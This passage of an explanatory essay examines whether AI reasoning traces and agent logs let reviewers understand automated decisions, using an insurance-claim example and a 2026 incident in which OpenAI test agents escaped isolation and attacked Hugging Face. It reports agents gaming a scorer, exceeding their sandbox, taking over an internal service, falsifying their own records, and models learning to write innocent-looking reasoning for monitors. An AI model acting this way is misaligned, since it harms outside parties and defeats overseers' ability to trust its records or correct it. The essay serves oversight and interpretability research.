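Researchers measure the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning it produced. If the hinted answer is still more likely, the hint acted at least partly through the reasoning. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning hadn't mentioned the professor. This is good evidence that written reasoning is not always an explanation added after the model has decided on its answer. But when a larger model, Qwen3-32B, found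 the answer in a data tag, its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

Their figures are somewhat uncertain because the judge that labelled the texts was inaccurate. Only 36% of the texts it labelled as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. But they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words.

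Much of the disagreement is about what "faithful" should mean. Barez and colleagues require the text to include every factor that was causally important, though not every internal computation, so it must mention a hint that reversed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava ask whether the stated reasoning contributed to the answer. A text that omits the hint can therefore be unfaithful by the first definition and still be faithful by the second.

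The stricter definition is better for someone like Hallam. Suppose a note about an earlier claim led C to write a long passage about the late invoice, and that passage then led C to recommend refusal. The passage would have affected the recommendation, but Hallam would respond to it by sending proof of when the plumber came, even though she needed to challenge the note.

### Informative without being complete

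Written reasoning can help someone watch for misconduct even if it isn't fully faithful. If a model mentions a forbidden shortcut in only a quarter of the runs where it uses one, its reasoning can't guarantee that a given run is clean, but would probably reveal the problem over thousands of runs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues accept using reasoning to watch for misconduct, and cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that the reasoning of AI agents revealed that they were exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

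Baker and colleagues also found that when they rewarded models for reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving. The usefulness of written reasoning therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, which a customer usually can't check. Its usefulness can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

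Arcuschin and colleagues sensibly suggest using reasoning to find grounds for distrusting an answer, not to certify it. If C's reasoning gives 1 June as the policy's start date, a reviewer has found a mistake worth following up, whether or not it affected the outcome. A reviewer learns much less from reasoning that looks flawless.

### Reasoning inside a pipeline of agents

Most of these experiments involve one model and one question. In *Thoughts without Thinking*, Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning in a workflow that Intel is developing to help factory technicians. Separate agents plan the work, look up documents, write the answer and check it for safety. The researchers tested the workflow with 152 questions based on interviews with technicians, and 43 questions about assembling each of three toy vehicles, which stood in for factory equipment.

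The researchers ran the workflow with three small models and with versions of the same models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model. People and GPT-4o scored the answers from −1 for dangerous to 1 for correct. The reasoning versions scored significantly lower, and the quality of their reasoning was only weakly related to the quality of their answers. These were small models from early 2025, and the extra training may have changed more than whether they wrote out their reasoning. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, and the printed examples are more useful.

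In one example, a user asked what a toy truck's dump box is connected to. The reasoning began with the toy's assembly guide, turned to what a dump box "typically" is, and ended by describing clutches and gear shifters, which the toy doesn't have. The answer repeated all this. A reviewer can see where the reasoning stopped being about the toy, but not why. Manuvinakurike and colleagues suggest that the model may have fallen back on what is most familiar about trucks, or that something may have gone wrong with the document lookup. The reasoning refers to "a mention of a guide" but never quotes one, which is consistent with a lookup problem. A stored copy of the model's full input would show whether the guide was in it.

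In another example, the model's reasoning showed that its answer was guesswork. Asked how the system protects personal data, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was "not exactly sure about the specifics" and that "maybe" there was encryption. Its answer then listed encryption, access controls and regular audits as facts.

The third example has a fault that the paper doesn't mention. A user asked whether the system could communicate in several languages, and it answered that it could use only English. The reasoning printed beside this answer is identical to the reasoning for the data protection question and doesn't mention languages. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of Explanations in Agentic AI Systems*, a later article by Watkins, Moss and Manuvinakurike, describes the reasoning as having insisted on and justified the false claim that it could use only English, so the printed table may contain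 the wrong text. The fault is more serious if the workflow itself attached the wrong reasoning.

Watkins and colleagues compare the handoffs between agents to a game of telephone, in which each player passes on a slightly distorted message. Faithful reasoning does not prevent this distortion. Even if Hallam's assessors had described exactly how they compared 5 April with 1 May, their three accounts would not have mentioned the form, because none of them needed to reread it.

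### Raw text, a summary or nothing

All of these tests need the reasoning itself, which a customer may not have. What a provider returns can differ between models, as it has at OpenAI. The insurer should therefore record what it received for each call, because "reasoning" in a trace could mean the raw text or a summary.

A summary of a model's reasoning may omit things the reasoning included. If model A's summary doesn't mention the senior handler's opinion, the insurer can't tell whether A's reasoning also left it out. The published rates don't help, because they come from models whose reasoning the researchers could read in full. The insurer also can't cut or corrupt text it never received. It could put a summary in A's next prompt and edit that, but this would test how A responds to a new input, not how it used its original reasoning.

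The insurer can still test the handler's opinion like any other input, by rerunning A with and without it. If A refuses far more often with the opinion, the opinion matters, whether or not it would have appeared in A's reasoning. That comparison is better evidence of why A refused than a raw chain of thought that omits the opinion. But somebody first has to think that the opinion might have an influence. Reading raw reasoning is a good way to find possible influences, especially if the engineer samples it several times, since a factor may appear in only one response.

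### Reading the activations

Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for influences on the answer that don't appear in the written reasoning. As a model processes text, it produces activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers can try to translate these numbers into words or concepts, or change them and check whether the answer changes.

Barez and colleagues describe a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network used something like a table of approximate sums, while others handled the addition more exactly. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not what the network had done. In another case, a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps appeared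 to lead to 4, but the activations indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would fit.

Simpler methods have also found influences missing from the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava converted the activations at each layer into the words those activations most favoured. Words related to the hint appeared among these even when the written reasoning never used them, often where the model was starting a new step or about to state its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a model's lean towards yes or no was partly detectable before the reasoning began.

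Finding a concept in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model used it, any more than finding a sentence in its written reasoning does. To prove it, a researcher has to change the activations that seem to represent the concept and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues warn that such changes can also disturb other things. The most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models, and less demanding ones give only a rough picture or a correlation. Most methods work one token at a time, while a step of reasoning may span several sentences.

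All of them require access to the model's internals. The insurer could therefore hire a specialist to examine C, but not the intake model that misread Hallam's date, because that model runs on its provider's server. Only the provider could look for signs that the model had taken "04" as the month, and it would need the insurer's record of the exact input and model version to do so.

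## How much do these records help the people who review them?

A claims handler reviewing Ruth Hallam's refusal could read the form, the trace, the three assessments and any written reasoning, and still miss the date. Researchers have run few controlled studies of what people do with such material, and most used single answers from a language model rather than whole workflows. The most informative evidence on complete traces comes from a real investigation in the summer of 2026, when outside reviewers tried to work out why hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

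### Explanations make wrong answers more convincing too

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two studies. In the first, people thought aloud while using a language model's answers. Their reliance on an answer depended on its explanation, contradictions in that explanation, and sources. The second study varied these features in a controlled experiment with 308 people.

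Explanations led participants to accept more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. Clickable sources worked better, because they led participants to rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Noticing contradictions in an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

Accepting more answers of both kinds can raise a reviewer's overall accuracy while making the reviewer worse at catching mistakes. Let $q$ be the share of a model's yes-or-no recommendations that are right, and let $a_r$ and $a_w$ be the shares of right and wrong recommendations that a handler accepts. Then

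$$\text{handler's accuracy} = q\,a_r + (1-q)(1-a_w)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of recommendations are right. Without explanations, handlers accept 85% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, so they make the right decision 80% of the time. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, and their accuracy rises to 84%. An insurer could therefore measure a real improvement even though its handlers now catch 40% of the wrong recommendations instead of 60%, which would leave customers in Hallam's position worse off.

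Si and colleagues found a similar problem in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023). They had 80 people check factual claims using either a model's explanations or search results. Those who read explanations were faster and about as accurate, but they relied too heavily on wrong explanations. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than search results did.

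*One vs. Many* (2024) is the study closest to cross-model comparison. Lee and colleagues gave 252 people one or more passages that a language model had generated in answer to a question. When the passages were inconsistent, participants thought the model was less capable but understood the information better. This benefit was greater for people who read two passages than for those who read three. An insurer might therefore do better to show a handler two conflicting assessments than every assessment it has.

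A handler reviewing Hallam's refusal would see no conflict between the three recommendations, so the screen should show the claim record beside the form and model C's doubt beside its recommendation.

### Finding a fault in a long run

Engineers who debug agents usually know that something went wrong but have to find out where. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers, who had trouble finding errors in long conversations between agents. The researchers then built AGDebugger, which displays the agents' messages and gives an overview of long histories. An engineer can pause the agents or send a message to one or all of them. The engineer can also return to an earlier point, edit a message and continue from there.

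In a study with 14 participants, being able to go back and change a message proved important for debugging. This makes sense because replaying the workflow can test a cause that reviewers only suspected from reading the record. But 14 people are too few to measure how much faster engineers find faults this way, or how often they blame the wrong step.

Even expert annotators needed roughly half an hour per trace in the studies of failed runs. At that speed, an insurer that refused 1,000 claims a month would need about 500 hours a month, or three full-time employees, to review every refusal. Review at this speed is affordable for complaints but probably not for every automated decision.

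A generated narrative would save time, but a reader who finds it satisfying may not have understood what happened. Ehsan and colleagues (2026), whom Vineis and colleagues cite, warn that showing a model's chain of thought can create an illusion of explainability. They want explanations to help people understand a system, not just expose its reasoning. The human evaluation by Vineis and colleagues does not settle this concern. Their raters scored the narratives for faithfulness, completeness, language and overall satisfaction, and high scores on all four would not show that a reader makes better decisions with the narrative than without it.

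An insurer could test how much these records help by giving handlers old claims whose correct outcome it knows. It would randomly assign handlers to see only the refusal letter, the letter and the trace, or the letter, the trace and a comparison of the models. It would then count the mistakes they caught, the correct refusals they overturned and the minutes they spent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of mistakes caught from 50% to 70%, it would need about 93 faulty claims in each group, and more if a few handlers reviewed most of them.

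### The records of an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 1,200 of them used the resulting message board. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

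OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. The paper uses "transcript" to mean the trace of a single agent.

| Evidence | What the reviewers received | Main gap |
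|---|---|---|
| Main message board | 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with raw chains of thought | Many lack a small part of the agent's activity, and none has exact times for individual actions |
| OpenAI's researchers | Conversations with nine of them | OpenAI's own investigation was still going on |
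| The model behind about 95% of the agents | No access | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |

These records are far better than most reviewers will have, especially the raw chains of thought. But Wijk and colleagues did not have the main model, so they could not replay any of its runs.

They also could not read everything, because most transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Even a transcript of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of that length would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

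### How the reviewers chose what to read

The first transcripts the reviewers received were a poor sample. OpenAI had selected about 285 of them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To measure what was missing, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the reviewers could at first trace only three of those to agents in their set. OpenAI repeated the test on more messages and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

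OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had found these with a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The reviewers repeated their test with another 100 messages and linked 99 of them to agents in the larger set. They concluded that these agents had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That may be right, but a 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 extends down to about 94.6%.

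The test was worth the effort because the reviewers learned more from the larger set. They didn't discover until their third visit that some agents had altered their own records, something an earlier search for deception had missed. A sample selected for known signs of trouble is likely to miss problems nobody has thought of yet.

They also had to estimate when each action happened from moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that returned the date. When they hid known times and estimated them from the surrounding ones, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A timestamp on every action would have made this unnecessary.

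### When AI agents do the reading

Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did most of the reading. They searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people, then summarised what they found. The reviewers read many board messages and selected passages from transcripts, and checked the summaries when they could. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

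The analysing agents wrote well over a thousand pages, so the reviewers had a second set of records too long to read. For at least three of the twelve searches, the reviewers didn't have time to absorb much of the latest analysis. They also found serious errors. One agent left out a lot of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysing agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent reviewed that analysis and made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

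Another weakness of using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst was that about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but they doubt they would have detected a lie. A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts. It might have made many of the same errors, but it would have had no direct connection to the incident.

Even so, the reviewers could not have done this investigation in six days without AI agents. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but nobody had enough time for 1,300 transcripts of this length.

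### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents that broke in were mainly trying to learn the workings of the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. The first public accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

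Many of the exercises (30% to 40%, according to ExploitGym's developers) were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. Agents given impossible exercises looked for other ways to get a passing score, and inferred from a paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The transcripts show that the agents relied on this belief, but reviewers needed outside information to know that it was false.

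The main evidence about motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An analysing agent read their transcripts and labelled the reasons they gave for joining. One agent could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tests | 89 |
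| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two counts are too close to establish which reason mattered more. When the analysing agent had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. The reviewers say these two motives were often hard to separate. An agent could have wanted the record of an earlier attempt for the solution it contained, or to see how the scorer had treated that attempt. The reviewers also had no time to inspect the labels closely.

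The board provides separate evidence because it shows what the agents worked on before the attack. From 10 July, most messages were about ways to fool the scorer. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to search for solutions. Together, these facts make the scorer the more likely main motive, though the 60% figure could easily be wrong.

The distinction can affect which fix a developer chooses. A developer who thinks agents attacked a company to steal solutions might protect the solutions better. If the agents were instead looking for a way to pass an impossible task, that would do little, but removing the impossible tasks might help.

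The transcripts also show that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task. One explained its decision to continue with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

All of this describes reasons the agents wrote down, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model. The reviewers searched for agents that manipulated their own chains of thought to fool the scorer and found no evidence of any, which is somewhat reassuring. But OpenAI says it trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. That training could explain much of the behaviour even if no agent ever mentioned it. One researcher suggested this to the reviewers, but investigating it was outside their agreed scope.

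A replay would have tested the agents' stated motive better than more reading. An engineer could restart some agents just before they joined the attack and tell half of them that the scorer doesn't read transcripts. If that half joined much less often than the others, their belief about the scorer probably mattered. The engineer would need access to the main model and a safely isolated copy of the environment.

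### Records that the agents had altered

In this incident, some agents tried to make their traces misleading because they expected the scorer to read them. Reviewers normally assume that a trace shows what an agent did, but at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain an altered command or result. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

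All the alterations the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to recognise. But their search missed some known examples, and they could not rule out subtler ones. Hashes would not help, because these entries were already false when the software logged them. To check that a lookup happened and what it returned, the insurer would need a second record that its agents cannot access, such as one kept by the policy database.

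### What the review left open

A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. The reviewers suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs but could not find out what, so they don't know what those agents would have done next or whether their attempts to cheat would have worked.

The scope that OpenAI had agreed with the reviewers did not cover other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. These questions are among the most important for deciding whether a later model is safe, and reading more of the same transcripts could only partly answer them.

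Readers of the published review see less evidence than the reviewers did. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and limited the review to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The reviewers' private version had more than 100, and they had to paraphrase some of the others for publication. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

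A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for these restrictions and asks for access and editorial independence like the NTSB's. The NTSB is the US agency that investigates air crashes. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

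### Warnings before the attack

The outside review contains little about whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a study covering only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the official start, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The account of earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI's own technical report, which the reviewers did not check.

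| Date in 2026 | What was there to see | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 May | Agents in training left notes for one another | |
| Around 26 May | Agents used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected unusual network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found a message board; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
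| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led to a wider investigation | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack |

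OpenAI made the connection nine days after the main attack began, 23 days after its responders first linked a message board to ExploitGym, and 69 days after an agent left the first note.

The delay happened even though records existed and people had read some of them. On 27 June, responders already understood that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the messages meant. The important detail was lost between the responders and those leaders, much as C's remark was lost between the assessment and the refusal of Hallam's claim.

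Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but points out that this is easier to see in hindsight. That is reasonable for May, when an agent's note asking for a missing file may not have looked dangerous. The argument is weaker for July, because responders knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. To judge the earlier decisions, an outsider would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

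OpenAI's records alone were also not enough to identify the attack. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies established the connection by comparing their findings.

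OpenAI says that the automated safeguards it uses on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, and it plans to monitor more chains of thought. This could lead someone to look at a record sooner, but it would not have changed what happened on 27 June, when the monitoring worked and people decided to let the test continue. Likewise, if an insurer added an alert for assessors' remarks missing from the final decision, someone would still have to understand why the late invoice mattered and have the authority to stop the letter before it reached Hallam.
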